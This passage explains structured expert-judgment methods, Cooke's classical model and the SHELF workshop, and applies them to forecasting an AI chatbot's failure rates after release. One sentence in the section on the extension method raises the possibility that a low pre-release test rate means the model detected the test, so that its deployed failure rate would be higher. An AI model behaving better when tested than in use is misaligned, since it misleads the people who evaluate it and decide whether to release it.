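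Here are the scores for some possible results on ten questions.

| Below 5% quantile | 5% to 50% | 50% to 95% | Above 95% quantile | T | Statistical accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 0.89 | 0.83 |
| 0 | 4 | 5 | 1 | 1.50 | 0.68 |
| 0 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 2.11 | 0.55 |
| 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 6.22 | 0.10 |
| 0 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 11.77 | 0.008 |

An expert whose intervals contain all ten true values scores less than Ana, because about one in ten 90% intervals should miss the true value. Four misses lower the score far more when they are all on one side than when they are evenly split. The top score on ten questions is 0.83, because a score of 1 would require 5% of the true values, or half a value, to fall below the 5% quantile. An expert needs at least 20 questions to score 1.

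### From scores to weights

Anyone can avoid misses by giving enormous intervals, so the analyst also scores how concentrated each expert's distributions are. For each question the analyst takes the smallest range that contains every expert's quantiles and the true value, and extends it by 10% at both ends. If r₁ to r₄ are the shares of that range that lie in the expert's four intervals, the *information score* for the question is

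I = p₁ ln(p₁/r₁) + p₂ ln(p₂/r₂) + p₃ ln(p₃/r₃) + p₄ ln(p₄/r₄).

This compares the expert's distribution with a uniform one, which would score zero. When the answers span several powers of ten, the analyst does the same with their logarithms. On a range from 0 to 100, an expert with quantiles of 5, 15 and 25 scores about 1.2, and one with 30, 50 and 70 scores 0.55. But Hanea and Nane point out that an expert with 15, 17 and 75 scores 1.15, even though the 90% interval is 60 points wide. The score is high because that expert put 45% of the probability between 15 and 17.

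An expert's weight is proportional to

statistical accuracy × average information score,

or zero if the accuracy is below a cut-off. Suppose Ana's average information score is 1.2. Ben, who likes narrow intervals, scores 2.4, but his ten answers produce the last row of the table. Ana's product is 0.82 and Ben's is 0.02, so Ana gets about 98% of the weight. This is typical. Within one panel, information scores usually differ by a factor of about three and accuracy scores by several powers of ten, so an expert cannot make up for poor accuracy with narrow intervals.

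To set the cut-off, the analyst tries each expert's accuracy score in turn and pools the experts who reach it. The analyst then scores each pool on the calibration questions as if it were another expert, and keeps the cut-off whose pool has the highest product of accuracy and informativeness. This often leaves a single expert with all the weight.

The weights just described are *global* weights, the same for every question. With *item* weights, the analyst uses each question's own information score instead of the average, so experts who give an unusually wide interval lose influence on that question. This makes sense if experts can tell which questions they know less about. In the 33 studies below, item weights gave a better product than global weights in 14, the same in 13 and a worse one in six. This comparison used only the questions that had set the weights.

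The analyst then averages the experts' probabilities. Averaging their quantiles is easier, but it is a mistake. If one expert's 90% interval runs from 0 to 1 and another's from 10 to 11, averaging the endpoints gives an interval from 5 to 6, where neither expert expects the answer to be.

### In what sense the rule is proper

A scoring rule is *strictly proper* if experts can get their best expected score only by stating what they believe. The classical model's score has this property only in the long run. In the *Supplementary Online Material for Cross Validation of Classical Model*, Cooke (2016) proves that with enough independent questions, true probabilities earn a higher expected score than any given false ones. If the stated probabilities are right, the distribution of T approaches chi-square and the expected score stays above zero. If they are wrong by any fixed amount, T grows in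 proportion to the number of questions and the score approaches zero. Multiplying by an information score doesn't change this if the information score is bounded. The proof also needs the cut-off, which is one reason the model has one.

Over ten questions, unlike in the long run, an expert can sometimes raise their accuracy score by giving an interval they don't believe. Suppose an expert's intervals are so wide that all ten will contain the truth, with five true values above the expert's medians and five below. By deliberately giving one absurdly low interval, this expert can raise their accuracy score from 0.55 to 0.68. Few experts would try this, but the example also shows that the score depends only on how many true values fall in each interval, not on which questions the expert got wrong.

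The usual alternative is to score each answer separately with a strictly proper rule and add up the scores. Cooke objects that an expert who gives a coin a 1/2 chance of heads would then get the same total whether 100 tosses produced 100 heads or 50. That is true, but a rival who had said 0.9 would score far higher on the 100 heads, so comparing their totals would still favour the right expert. The better argument for Cooke's rule is that it tests how often an expert's intervals miss the true value, which is what an analyst most wants to know about them.

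### The 33 studies

*Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) covers 33 studies that clients commissioned between 2006 and March 2015. The panels had 4 to 21 experts, who answered 7 to 17 calibration questions. The subjects included child obesity grants, sheep scab, Icelandic eruptions and errors by flight crews, but none of the studies was about software or AI.

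Most of the experts scored poorly on statistical accuracy. In the same 33 studies, Colson and Cooke count 87 experts with a score above 0.05 and 233 below it. About a third scored under 0.0001. In the Great Lakes study, scores ranged from 0.45 down to about one in a billion, although all nine experts had strong credentials. But about four panels in five had at least one expert above 0.05, and about two-thirds had two or more. An analyst can therefore usually find a statistically accurate expert on a panel, if a few calibration questions are enough to identify one.

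On the calibration questions, the performance-weighted pool had a higher product of accuracy and information than the equally weighted pool in 32 of the 33 studies, and on average the product was 3.4 times as high. But the analysts had used those same questions to set the weights and choose the cut-off, which biases the comparison in favour of performance weighting. The target questions would make a fair test, but their answers rarely become known.

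Colson and Cooke therefore used *cross-validation*, which means using some of the calibration questions to set the experts' weights and the rest to test them. There are 45 ways to choose eight questions out of ten. For each choice, they computed the weights from the eight, pooled the experts' judgments and scored the pool on the other two. They then averaged the 45 scores and divided the result by the corresponding average for equal weights.

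Performance weights beat equal weights in 26 of the 33 studies. If the two methods were equally good, the chance of a result that lopsided would be roughly 1 in 1,000. The typical advantage was a factor of 3.4 when the weights were tested on the questions used to set them, but only 1.44 on other questions, so most of the apparent gain came from reusing the same questions. In the Great Lakes study, the advantage fell from more than tenfold to 2%.

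Using 80% of the questions to set the weights also helped performance weights a little. Averaged over all shares, they won in 23 of the 33 studies, and the probability of at least 23 wins by chance is still only about 1 in 55. Colson and Cooke have good reasons for preferring 80%, chiefly that weights based on two or three questions are too erratic to resemble those an analyst would use.

Earlier cross-validations had given mixed results. The decision analyst Robert Clemen removed one question at a time, recalculated the weights from the rest and predicted the missing answer. Performance weights did better in 9 of 14 studies, which could easily be chance. Two other researchers used the same procedure and found a significant advantage across a set of 28 studies but not across a set of 40.

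Cooke replies that removing one question at a time is biased against performance weights, and illustrates this with a coin. One expert gives heads a chance of 0.8, another gives it 0.2, and the coin lands heads and tails equally often. The experts deserve equal weight over the full set of tosses, and their pool correctly gives heads 0.5. Removing one tail raises the first expert's weight to 0.8, because the remaining tosses include more heads than tails. The new pool gives tails only 0.32, and the analyst then tests it on the removed tail. Removing a head likewise makes the pool underrate heads. Over ten tosses, this makes the pool look about 100 times worse than it is.

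The argument is sound, and a milder form of the bias should affect Colson and Cooke's own test, which makes their 26 wins somewhat more impressive. But the example also shows how much a single question can change the weights.

### Narrower distributions, less often right

When analysts set performance weights using 80% of the questions, the performance-weighted pool had twice the information score of the equally weighted pool but only about three-quarters of its statistical accuracy. It still had the higher combined score, which is the product of the two.

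In *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020) extended the database to 49 studies with 530 experts and found the same pattern. Performance weights outperformed equal weights in 42 of the 49 studies, which would happen by chance about once in five million times. Performance weights had an average accuracy of 0.43, compared with 0.54 for equal weights. A perfectly accurate expert would average 0.5, so Cooke and his colleagues consider the loss modest. They add that doubling the information score roughly halves the width of the 90% intervals.

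The loss may be larger than those averages suggest, because a test on two or three questions can hardly detect poor accuracy. A pool whose 90% intervals miss one of two true values still scores 0.19 for accuracy. Whether narrower intervals justify some loss of accuracy also depends on the decision. A company that will delay a release if the failure rate could exceed 20 per 100,000 cares mostly about the upper end of the distribution, where an interval that is too narrow does more harm than one that is too wide. The product of accuracy and information does not account for this difference in harm.

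The studies closest to failure rates are too few to be conclusive. The ratio for performance weights was 7.5 for flight-crew errors, 1.0 for air traffic controllers' errors and 0.8 for cast-iron gas pipes. Their lowest ratio, 0.44, came from a study of surgical procedures in which the best of eight experts had an accuracy of only 0.03.

Of the features Colson and Cooke checked, the best expert's accuracy best predicted how much performance weights helped. The typical ratio was 1.54 when the best expert scored above 0.05 and 1.14 when no expert did. Panel size and the number of calibration questions made little difference. If everyone on a panel does badly, the formula can still give all the weight to the least bad expert, and Hanea and Nane think equal weights are a much better choice in that case.

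### Are the differences between experts just luck?

Equal weights would be reasonable if experts' scores differed mostly by luck, because some were tired that day or happened to get questions that suited them. Cooke and colleagues tested this by scrambling the panels. For a panel of 15, a computer created an artificial expert by randomly drawing one of the 15 real answers to each question. It created a second from the remaining answers, and so on until none remained. If luck explains the scores, those in real panels should resemble those in scrambled ones.

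They scrambled each of the 49 panels 1,000 times. In 42 panels, the real experts' average accuracy was higher than in the typical scrambled panel, compared with about 25 expected by luck. In 20 panels, it was higher than in 95% of the scrambled panels, compared with two or three expected by luck. Scrambling lowers the average because it spreads a good expert's answers among many artificial experts, who all then score close to zero. They estimate that luck alone might explain the results in about one panel in five.

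This is strong evidence that some experts are consistently better than others at giving intervals, at least within one set of questions. The authors also argue that the test counts against equal weights, because equal weights could match or beat performance weights only if the differences between experts were random. This does not follow, because equal weights could do just as well if experts differed a great deal but ten questions were too few to rank the best of them. The cross-validation is better evidence on how the two kinds of weights compare.

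The scrambling test also cannot distinguish skill from one lucky opinion that affects many answers. If an expert correctly guesses that political violence will rise worldwide, all of that expert's regional forecasts will look good. Scrambling would break up this run of good answers, so the lucky guess would be counted as skill.

### Ten questions are few

Hanea and Nane use an example to show that some differences in score mean little. Two experts give the same 5% and 95% quantiles on ten questions, and their medians differ only on four questions, where the first expert's median is exactly the true value. A true value equal to the median counts as falling below it, so too many of the true values count as below the first expert's medians. As a result, the first expert scores 0.39 and the second 0.83. Hanea and Nane warn against concluding that the second expert is much better calibrated, but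 the formula would give that expert about twice the weight.

They add that with ten questions T does not closely follow the chi-square distribution, and they recommend at least 15 questions instead of the eight to ten usually advised.

An error of a factor of two hardly matters when most differences between experts are much larger. Across the 33 studies, the best expert's accuracy was typically about 900,000 times the worst expert's. Ten questions are enough to identify the experts who should have little influence, but they are much less reliable for dividing the weight among the most accurate experts. In a 2018 study of ice sheets with 20 experts and 16 calibration questions, Cooke and colleagues calculated the weights from every possible set of 13 questions. Eight experts received some weight at least once, and for seven of them the weight ranged from 0 to 1. Cooke and colleagues accept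 that cross-validation supports the method but not any particular set of weights.

### Calibration questions that share a cause

The chi-square curve also assumes that the questions are independent. Suppose the ten calibration questions are about the rates of ten kinds of failure in one earlier release of a chatbot. If a new search tool raised several of those rates at once, the four true values above Ben's 95% quantiles may all be due to that one change, but the curve treats them as four independent misses.

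In October 2026, Calleo, in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (2026), worked out a correction. When questions share a cause, T tends to be larger than the chi-square curve allows, even for a perfectly calibrated expert. Calleo calls the average inflation the *design effect*, δ. In its simplest form, the correction replaces the number of questions with an effective number,

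effective N = N/δ,

which is the same as dividing T by δ. If δ is 2, Ben's ten questions are worth five. His T falls from 11.77 to 5.89 and his accuracy rises from 0.008 to 0.12. Ana's rises too, from 0.68 to 0.86, but by a much smaller factor, so Ben's share of the weight goes from 2% to about 21%.

Adding more questions of the same kind does not solve the problem. If the correlation between every pair of questions is at least 0.25, any number of them is equivalent to at most about 15 independent questions. In Calleo's simulations with strong dependence, up to 68% of perfectly calibrated experts received an ordinary score below 0.05, when only 5% should have. Experts who were well calibrated but poorly informed were affected most, because with better information they would have anticipated part of the shared surprise.

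Calleo then re-examined 45 published studies. With the ordinary score, 75% of the experts were below 0.05. An assumed design effect of 2 would reduce this to 53% and would shift more than 5% of the weight in 44% of the studies. The true design effect is unknown for most of the 45 studies. In three studies whose questions repeated similar quantities across regions and periods, Calleo estimated that 18 to 21 questions gave only as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones. The panel on political violence still looked poor after the correction. All 15 experts had scored below 0.001, and the best corrected score was only 0.047.

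The estimates are rough, and no formula can fix this. If all the true values turn out higher than an expert expected, the expert may tend to guess low, or one surprise may have raised them all, and we cannot tell which from a single set of outcomes. The 21 questions on political violence are equivalent to anywhere from 8 to 15 independent ones, depending on how far the dependence is assumed to extend.

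The correction also left the pooled forecasts in Calleo's simulations about as good as before or slightly worse, because the ordinary score's excessive penalties fell mostly on experts who were poorly calibrated. So the correction is more useful for judging whether an expert or a panel is acceptable than for setting weights.

It also casts some doubt on the 26 wins out of 33. If a random split puts related questions on both sides, the same surprise affects both the weights and the test, and experts who happened to be right about it score well in both. Calleo recommends keeping related questions on the same side. For AI releases, that means setting the weights on some releases and testing them on others.

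### Questions unlike the target

The method depends on assuming that experts who do well on calibration questions also do well on target questions. Cross-validation cannot test this, because it only compares calibration questions with one another. Hanea and Nane mention a couple of studies that give some reason for caution, in which experts who were better at giving quantiles for single quantities tended to be worse at judging how quantities depend on each other. They conclude that calibration questions should have exactly the same format as the target questions and require the same kind of reasoning, not just memory.

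The assumption is more plausible when the calibration questions closely resemble the target questions, but an expert who predicted last year's failure rates well may have no more insight than other experts into a chatbot that can now send email and spend money. Once a release is in use, its developer could check whether the experts with the best calibration scores also gave the best forecasts.

### What the effort buys

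Finding calibration questions takes a good knowledge of the subject, and experts have to spend time answering them. Cooke and colleagues think the larger obstacle is finding analysts who are comfortable with p-values and scoring rules and can explain them to the client. In response to complaints about time, they say that most of it goes into writing precise target questions, which any serious study needs anyway.

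Their own data suggest that much of the benefit comes from averaging experts' whole distributions instead of their medians, before any performance weighting. In one study, 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 samples of raw ground beef had tested positive for salmonella in 2016. The correct number was 200. The average of the experts' medians was 533, but the median of their averaged distributions was close to 200, with or without performance weights. Across the 49 studies, the typical error from averaging medians was 1.46 times the error from pooling distributions with equal weights, and 1.65 times the error from pooling them with performance weights. By these figures, performance weights reduce the error of equal-weight pooling by about 12%.

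That comparison covers only middle estimates, and the case for performance weights depends more on the intervals. Still, a developer with time for only one improvement should ask experts for distributions and pool them with equal weights.

Calibration questions are worth asking even if the analyst then uses equal weights, because they test the pool as well as the individual experts. In the Great Lakes study, the equally weighted pool had an accuracy of 0.044, so its intervals might be unreliable. The performance-weighted pool scored 0.93, but on the same questions used to set its weights. Colson and Cooke suggest cross-validating within each study, which takes only computer time, and considering equal weights if performance weights do worse.

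Easier ways to identify the best experts have not worked. Colson and Cooke review research that found experts' ratings of one another follow experience and publications but do not match performance on calibration questions. Weighting experts by citations can produce pooled estimates with very low accuracy.

### The far tail

Experts can use the classical model to estimate the rate of a failure that happens once in 10,000 replies. They give 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles for the rate as they would for any other number, preferably after answering calibration questions about rates that are just as small. The model does not help them find a failure rate so high that the true rate has only a 1 in 10,000 chance of exceeding it.

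Statistical accuracy depends on how many true values fall above an expert's 95% quantile, but not on how far above. The score falls by the same amount whether the true failure rate is 10% higher than that quantile or 1,000 times higher. The information score is also insensitive to the tails. Two experts can therefore have identical scores but very different beliefs about extreme outcomes.

More calibration questions would not help in practice. Suppose an expert gives an upper bound with a stated 1 in 10,000 chance of being too low. To be 95% sure that the real chance is below 1 in 1,000, the analyst would need about 3,000 independent questions without a miss, and the 49 studies together had 580.

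Beyond the 95% quantile, the pooled distribution reflects a convention more than anyone's opinion. The analyst spreads the last 5% of each expert's probability evenly up to the end of the range, which depends partly on the other experts' answers. Ana's quantiles for the deployment ratio were 0.5, 2 and 8, and Ben's were 1.3, 2 and 3. If they are the only experts and the analyst works with logarithms, the range ends at 10.6. Ben's chance of a ratio above 5 is then 3%, whereas a bell curve through the same quantiles gave about 1 in 10,000.

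The same convention gives any ratio above 10.6 zero probability, although a bell curve through Ana's quantiles gives it about 2%. If the test rate is 4 failures per 100,000 replies, the pooled distribution would rule out a deployed rate of 50 per 100,000. An analyst who needs the far tail should ask the experts about it directly, for example by asking for a 99% quantile and their reasons for it, and tell the client that the calibration scores are not evidence that these answers are accurate.

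## A SHELF workshop on long-term illness in 2035

In the classical model, experts never hear one another's reasons. If an expert misreads a question, the formula lowers that expert's weight and nobody finds out why. The Sheffield Elicitation Framework, or SHELF, brings the experts together so that they can discover such misunderstandings, and it follows a fixed sequence of steps to limit how much meeting distorts their judgment. O'Hagan and a fellow statistician, Jeremy Oakley, developed it at the University of Sheffield and released the first version in 2008, according to O'Hagan's web page *SHELF*.

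In July 2014, O'Hagan ran a SHELF workshop for Horizon 2035, a project to help England's Department of Health plan its workforce. The planners wanted to know how many long-term physical conditions, such as diabetes and heart disease, people aged 85 and over would have in 2035. O'Hagan describes the day step by step in *Expert Knowledge Elicitation*, with some details changed to make the method clearer.

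### Before the first judgment

Five experts took part: a statistician who modelled chronic disease, a director of public health, an official for the allied health professions, a health policy analyst and an epidemiologist. O'Hagan recommends four to eight people who will listen to one another, and advises against inviting anyone who would naturally defer to another member. An AI developer following this advice would not put a manager and that manager's staff on the same panel.

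The organisers began with an *evidence dossier*, a single document of the most relevant data. They sent the experts a draft in advance and added any missing data the experts knew of. The dossier counters the *availability heuristic*, people's habit of relying on evidence that comes easily to mind, such as recent results or their own work. A dossier for a chatbot would list the test counts and the deployment ratios of earlier releases, so that experts would not focus only on last month's embarrassing incident.

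Training, a practice elicitation and a review of the dossier took the whole morning, and the group did not start on the over-85s until 14:15. Written instructions may not be enough to replace this preparation. When the European Food Safety Authority first tried a related method by email, it sent the experts detailed instructions, and their answers showed that they had either not read or not understood them.

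Next, everyone had to agree on exactly what they were judging. The experts did not estimate the number of conditions directly. If X is the percentage change in the rate of conditions per thousand people, then

number in 2035 = rate in 2012 × (1 + X/100) × population in 2035, in thousands.

Good data existed for the 2012 rate and the future population, so the experts had to judge only X. O'Hagan calls this kind of rewriting *elaboration*. The deployment ratio serves the same purpose for an AI system.

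Even a careful project can define a quantity inconsistently. *Horizon 2035*, a poster about the project by Cave, Lyscom and colleagues, describes the quantity as the change in workforce effort due to long-term physical conditions, beyond population growth and ageing. This equals O'Hagan's X only if each condition takes as much work in 2035 as it did in 2012. An expert who expected better treatments to save nurses' time would give different answers to the two versions.

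Another SHELF panel went further to make sure its members meant the same thing. Jurek, Balthazar and colleagues (2021), in *Response (minimum clinically relevant change) in ASD symptoms after an intervention*, asked experts how large a change on an autism rating scale matters to patients. The experts first took a course on the scale's scoring rules and scored two clinical cases, which showed how closely they agreed. Experts on chatbot failures could likewise grade the same few dozen transcripts before estimating a failure rate.

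### Private judgments

Each expert then privately wrote down a *plausible range*, with a lower bound L and an upper bound U outside which they would be very surprised to find the true value. The facilitator asked them to imagine hearing that the true value lay just outside their range. An expert who could believe this should widen the range. This step comes first to counter overconfidence, because it makes people consider the extremes before they settle on a single estimate. The facilitator also told the group the lowest L and highest U anyone had given, and let them widen their ranges again.

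The experts next gave a median M, with X equally likely to be above or below it, and then two quartiles, Q₁ and Q₃, which split each half again:

P(X < Q₁) = P(Q₁ < X < M) = P(M < X < Q₃) = P(X > Q₃) = ¼.

The facilitator suggested no numbers, to avoid anchoring the experts. Their own L and U can also act as anchors, but O'Hagan expects the two effects on the median to roughly cancel out.

They may not cancel out for failure rates, which can span several powers of ten. If an expert's plausible range is 1 to 1,000 failures per 100,000 replies, the middle of the range is about 500 on an ordinary scale but 32 on a logarithmic one. An expert who starts from 500 and adjusts too little will give an estimate that is far too high. The facilitator should show the range in powers of ten, or ask about the deployment ratio, which usually varies less.

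SHELF offers two other methods for this stage. In the *tertile* method, experts divide the possible values into three equally likely parts instead of four. In the *roulette* method, they divide the plausible range into about ten bins and place counters in them. Three counters in one bin and one in the next mean the expert considers the first three times as likely. People find roulette easy, but they tend to spread their counters too evenly, and some arrange them into a pleasing shape. O'Hagan recommends quartiles or tertiles for these reasons.

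The software fits a curve to each expert's median and quartiles, and uses L and U only if the analyst wants a curve with fixed ends. In the classical model, experts usually give 5% and 95% quantiles instead of quartiles. O'Hagan thinks this is unwise because, as his taxi experiment suggested, people take "95%" to mean little more than "almost sure". To give quartiles, an expert only has to judge whether two ranges are equally likely.

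This is a real advantage, but any error in the quartiles grows towards the tails. If the curve is lognormal,

95% quantile / median = (Q₃ / median)^2.44.

If an expert puts Q₃ at 1.5 times the median when 2 times would have been right, the 95% quantile comes out at 2.7 times the median instead of 5.4. Modest overconfidence about the middle half of the distribution therefore halves the 95% quantile, and the expert may never notice because nobody asked for that quantile.

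### What an impartial observer would believe

Once the experts were content with their private judgments, the facilitator showed the group all the judgments and the curves fitted to them. Opinions differed widely, and the experts explained their reasons, citing evidence in the dossier where they could. At this stage the facilitator has to bring in quiet members, restrain loud ones and stop people from repeating themselves. O'Hagan also warns facilitators that an argument is no stronger because two people make it. A written record shows what people said but not who said it. These discussions can last for hours, though this one was fairly short.

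Experts still disagree after such a discussion, and O'Hagan thinks that forcing them to pretend to agree would produce a distribution with no clear meaning. The facilitator instead asks them what an imaginary *rational impartial observer*, or RIO, would believe after seeing their judgments and hearing the discussion. RIO would give more weight to the arguments that had held up better, without siding entirely with any one expert.

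If Ben gave his narrow interval without knowing about the chatbot's new search tool, an impartial observer would largely disregard it, whereas splitting the difference would still give it half the weight. Ben can accept the observer's judgement without having to announce that he has changed his mind.

But the experts decide what RIO thinks, and they may not be impartial. This matters when the people who know most about a system are those who built it. An AI developer's staff can sincerely try to imagine a neutral observer and still imagine one who shares their hopes for the release. At least some of the panel should come from outside the company.

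For the group's judgment, O'Hagan switched to the *probabilities* method, in which the facilitator names three values of X and the experts agree on RIO's probability that X is above or below each one. He picks a low and a high value, expecting a probability of 0.2 to 0.3 beyond each, and a middle value, expecting about 0.4 or 0.6 below it. He avoids 0.5 because it is an easy, lazy answer. If he asked for RIO's median instead, the experts would probably haggle over their own medians. They have already heard so many numbers by this stage that three more are unlikely to anchor them.

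The group gave a 20% chance that the rate of conditions among the over-85s would rise by more than 4%, although four of the five experts had privately given this at least a 25% chance. An equally weighted average of all five would have been at least 20%, and exactly 20% only if those four had all said 25% and the fifth had thought such a rise impossible. So the group gave a large increase a lower probability than its members had, on average, an hour or two earlier. O'Hagan writes that somebody questioned the figure and that the experts had reasons for keeping it, but the exchange is not in the record. He admits that readers will rightly wonder whether the result is defensible.

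Finally, the software fitted a curve to the three probabilities. The group rejected the first curve, a Student-t distribution, because it was symmetrical and their judgments were not. They accepted a lognormal distribution shifted to start at −2, which means that ln(X + 2) follows a bell curve. O'Hagan pointed out that this gave zero probability to a fall of more than 2% in the rate of conditions. That limit came from the choice of curve, since nobody had set out to judge it. The experts thought a larger fall unlikely enough to ignore, which is a bold assumption about two decades of medicine.

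The workshop produced two more distributions that day, for people under 18 and people aged 40 to 65, and the analysts interpolated between the three age groups. For the middle group, Cave and colleagues give a median increase of 4.25%, with quartiles of 2.6% and 6.9%. An increase above 4% was therefore more likely than not in middle age, compared with a 20% chance for the oldest group, though nobody can check any of these figures until 2035.

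### Groupthink and the facilitator

Groups that seek agreement tend to become too sure of themselves, which psychologists call *groupthink*. SHELF protects against this mainly by having members make private judgments before the discussion. If the group's distribution is much narrower than the spread of those judgments, and nothing in the discussion explains why, the facilitator should object on RIO's behalf.

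O'Hagan reports that, in his experience, experts asked to take RIO's view have always agreed on a distribution. This helps when a workshop has to finish in a day, but it does less to show that the distributions are right, because a group can also agree by giving in to its most confident member.

Much therefore depends on the facilitator. O'Hagan and Oakley write on the SHELF website that an untrained facilitator who follows the documentation carefully should be able to run a competent elicitation. But O'Hagan argues in his article that the facilitator's expertise is as important as the experts'. *Expert knowledge elicitation with SHELF* (O'Hagan, 2023) discloses that he works as a consultant on SHELF training. The article is more convincing. A template can remind a facilitator to challenge the group, but it takes experience to see that a junior member has stopped talking because a senior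 one frowned. Even the method's co-inventor forgot to record a challenge to the most questionable number of the day, and a beginner would miss more.

Studies that report using SHELF don't always follow its procedure. *Expert Judgment Supporting a Bayesian Network*, a study of survival with pancreatic cancer, reports using the method but combines the experts' distributions with a weighted linear pool. It also lists an impartial observer among the research team, although O'Hagan's RIO is fictional. Readers of any SHELF study should look for the record of the discussion before trusting that the study followed the method.

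In *Technical Support Document 26*, Oakley, Ren and colleagues (2025) adapt SHELF for judging how long patients will survive after a clinical trial has ended. Their version gives experts a firmer check on their judgments than a facilitator's questions. They wrote the document for submissions to NICE, the British body that evaluates new treatments, and found that most NICE appraisals had not used structured elicitation.

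Their main addition is *scenario testing*. Suppose half the patients are alive after three years, and the risk of death at that point is 10% a year. If that risk stays constant, 40.5% of the patients will be alive after five years. An expert who says 30% must expect the risk to rise, and can check whether there is a medical reason for that. In the draft of SHELF's *Elicitation Record* for survival, experts make this check after seeing one another's judgments and before revising their own.

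The same test would work well for a chatbot. If the last release had a deployment ratio of 1.5 and the new one's test rate is 4 per 100,000, an unchanged ratio means 6 failures per 100,000 replies in use. An expert whose median is 12 should be able to explain why the ratio would double, such as a new tool or a new group of users.

### One panel, two methods

Unlike the classical model, SHELF does not score its experts. In *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF*, Williams, Wilson and Wilson (2020) used both methods with a single panel at Newcastle University. They knew of no earlier direct comparison.

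The panel was three consultants in neurology and neurophysiology, with 8 to 25 years of research on motor neurone disease. They were helping to plan a trial of a new diagnostic test for the disease, and two of them had worked on the trial's funding application. Each answered ten calibration questions alone. When they met, the facilitators showed them everyone's answers without names, and the panel discussed each question and agreed on a distribution.

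The researchers then compared these distributions with the true answers. For the classical model, they calculated the experts' weights from nine questions and used them to predict the answer to the tenth, repeating this for every question.

| | Squared error of the median (lower is better) | Logarithmic score (lower is better) | Quadratic score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHELF | 18.8 | 34.9 | 0.64 |
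| Classical model | 14.7 | 36.3 | 0.50 |
| Equal weights | 26.6 | 37.3 | 0.51 |
| Expert 3 | 24.7 | 40.2 | 0.29 |
| Expert 2 | 26.9 | 45.9 | 0.19 |
| Expert 1 | 2,939.8 | 48.5 | 0.18 |

The first column measures only how close the median came to the truth. The logarithmic score is −ln f(r), where f(r) is the height of the distribution at the true value r, so a narrow distribution in the wrong place scores badly. The quadratic score also rewards height at the true value, but subtracts a penalty for concentration. The classical model had the best medians, but SHELF's distributions did best on both scores.

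SHELF's lead is small and, with only three experts and ten questions, could easily be due to chance. If the logarithmic scores are totals over the ten questions, as their size suggests, the gap of 1.4 means SHELF's distributions typically had about 15% higher density at the true value than the classical model's.

The comparison also favoured SHELF because its answers were the experts' second attempt. By then they had seen one another's answers, and facilitators were there to explain the questions. On two questions, the group moved closer to the truth after reconsidering the time period in the wording. The experts might have done the same alone if somebody had asked them to check their answers. A fairer test would have let them revise their private answers before the researchers calculated the weights.

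SHELF's distributions also tended to be narrower than those from either form of averaging, both on the calibration questions and on the quantities for the trial. Williams and colleagues accept that this could reflect shared knowledge or overconfidence. Shared knowledge is the more likely explanation on the calibration questions, since narrower distributions in the wrong places would have scored badly. The scores don't show which explanation is right for the trial, where two of the experts were judging a test they had sought money to study.

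The most useful finding is that Expert 1 did badly mainly on the four questions that asked for a number of people out of 100,000, while the other six asked for percentages. Williams and colleagues suspect that the change of scale caused this, and the three experts' views came closer together after they talked. The classical model gave Expert 1 no weight and split the weight 52% to 48% between the other two. Without those four questions, Expert 1 would have had the largest weight of the three, 45%.

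Experts can correct a misunderstanding during discussion, whereas scoring only penalizes them for it. But the calibration questions exposed the problem here, and SHELF allows a facilitator to ask them. The group can answer a few together, as this one did, and the analyst can then score the group's distributions even if no expert is weighted. Anyone who asks experts about failures per 100,000 replies should also let them practice with that scale first.

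*Developing a reference protocol for expert elicitation in healthcare decision making* reports little empirical evidence behind most choices of method, and favors having experts answer individually. The better reason to choose SHELF for an AI release is that the person who designed the tests, the person who built the search tool and the person who reads users' complaints each know something the others need.

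### The part of the curve that nobody judged

In the afternoon session on the over-85s, the experts gave no probability for an extreme outcome. The final curve assigns probabilities to such outcomes, but beyond the three values the group considered, its shape comes from the lognormal formula. Another formula could fit the same three judgments about equally well and give a very different chance of a disaster.

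The Centre for Workforce Intelligence's *Future demand for skills* (2015) ran a model of the health system 800 times, drawing different values from the experts' distributions each time. Demand for health and care work rose by 36% between 2013 and 2035 in the median run, with an 80% range from 27% to 44%. The results chart also has an outer band labelled "100 per cent confidence bounds", although according to the text beside it, the true value could fall outside. No set of distributions can justify that label, and these provide especially weak support for it because nobody judged their tails.

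This did little harm because a workforce plan depends mostly on the middle of the range, but a decision to release an AI system may depend on the upper tail. In SHELF's group stage, the facilitator chooses which values to ask about and can include the limit that matters for the decision. If the company would delay release above 20 failures per 100,000 replies, the facilitator should ask for RIO's probability that the rate is above 20. The experts may judge it poorly, as people often do with small probabilities, but they will at least have discussed the number on which the decision depends.

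### When the test result itself is unknown

O'Hagan and Oakley list examples of SHELF in use on the SHELF website, from workforce planning, autism, asthma, motor neurone disease and drug development at GlaxoSmithKline. None is about software or AI, so using SHELF to estimate a chatbot's failure rate means carrying the method over from medicine.

If the pre-release test is over, the experts can judge the deployment ratio just as O'Hagan's panel judged X. If the test has not yet run, they are uncertain about two related quantities, the failure rate in the test and the failure rate in use. Multiplying separate distributions for the test rate and the ratio would work only if the two were independent, and they may not be. An unusually low test rate could mean that the model is safe or that it detected the test, and in the second case the ratio would be high.

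SHELF's *extension method* deals with this by asking about one quantity first, then about the second for several possible values of the first. The experts give a full distribution for the second quantity at one of those values and only a median at the others. The analyst joins the medians and assumes the spread around them keeps the same form.

Suppose the experts' median for the test rate is 4 per 100,000, with quartiles of 2 and 8. The facilitator then asks what rate they would expect in use if the test rate turned out to be 2, 4 or 8 per 100,000.

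| Rate found in the test, per 100,000 | Median rate in use | Quartiles of the rate in use | Median deployment ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 3.8 and 9.8 | 3 |
| 4 | 8 | 5 and 13 | 2 |
| 8 | 14 | 8.8 and 22.8 | 1.75 |

The experts supply the three medians and the quartiles in the middle row. The other quartiles follow from assuming the same proportional spread, so they are always 0.625 and 1.625 times the median. If the company finds 2 per 100,000 in the test, it reads off a median of 6 for use, whereas a fixed ratio of 2 would have given 4.

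Working in this order also means the experts commit to an interpretation of each result before anyone knows which one will please management. Once a low result has arrived, a team will find it much harder to say that it looks suspicious.

Drug developers face a similar problem when a medicine has several related effects. The SHELF website lists a published example, a 2022 asthma case study by Holzhauer, Hampson and colleagues. But the questions are hard, because experts must imagine that they have learned something new and judge how their opinion would change. O'Hagan says there is essentially no research on which judgments of this kind people make most reliably, and warns that the wording of the questions may introduce unidentified biases.

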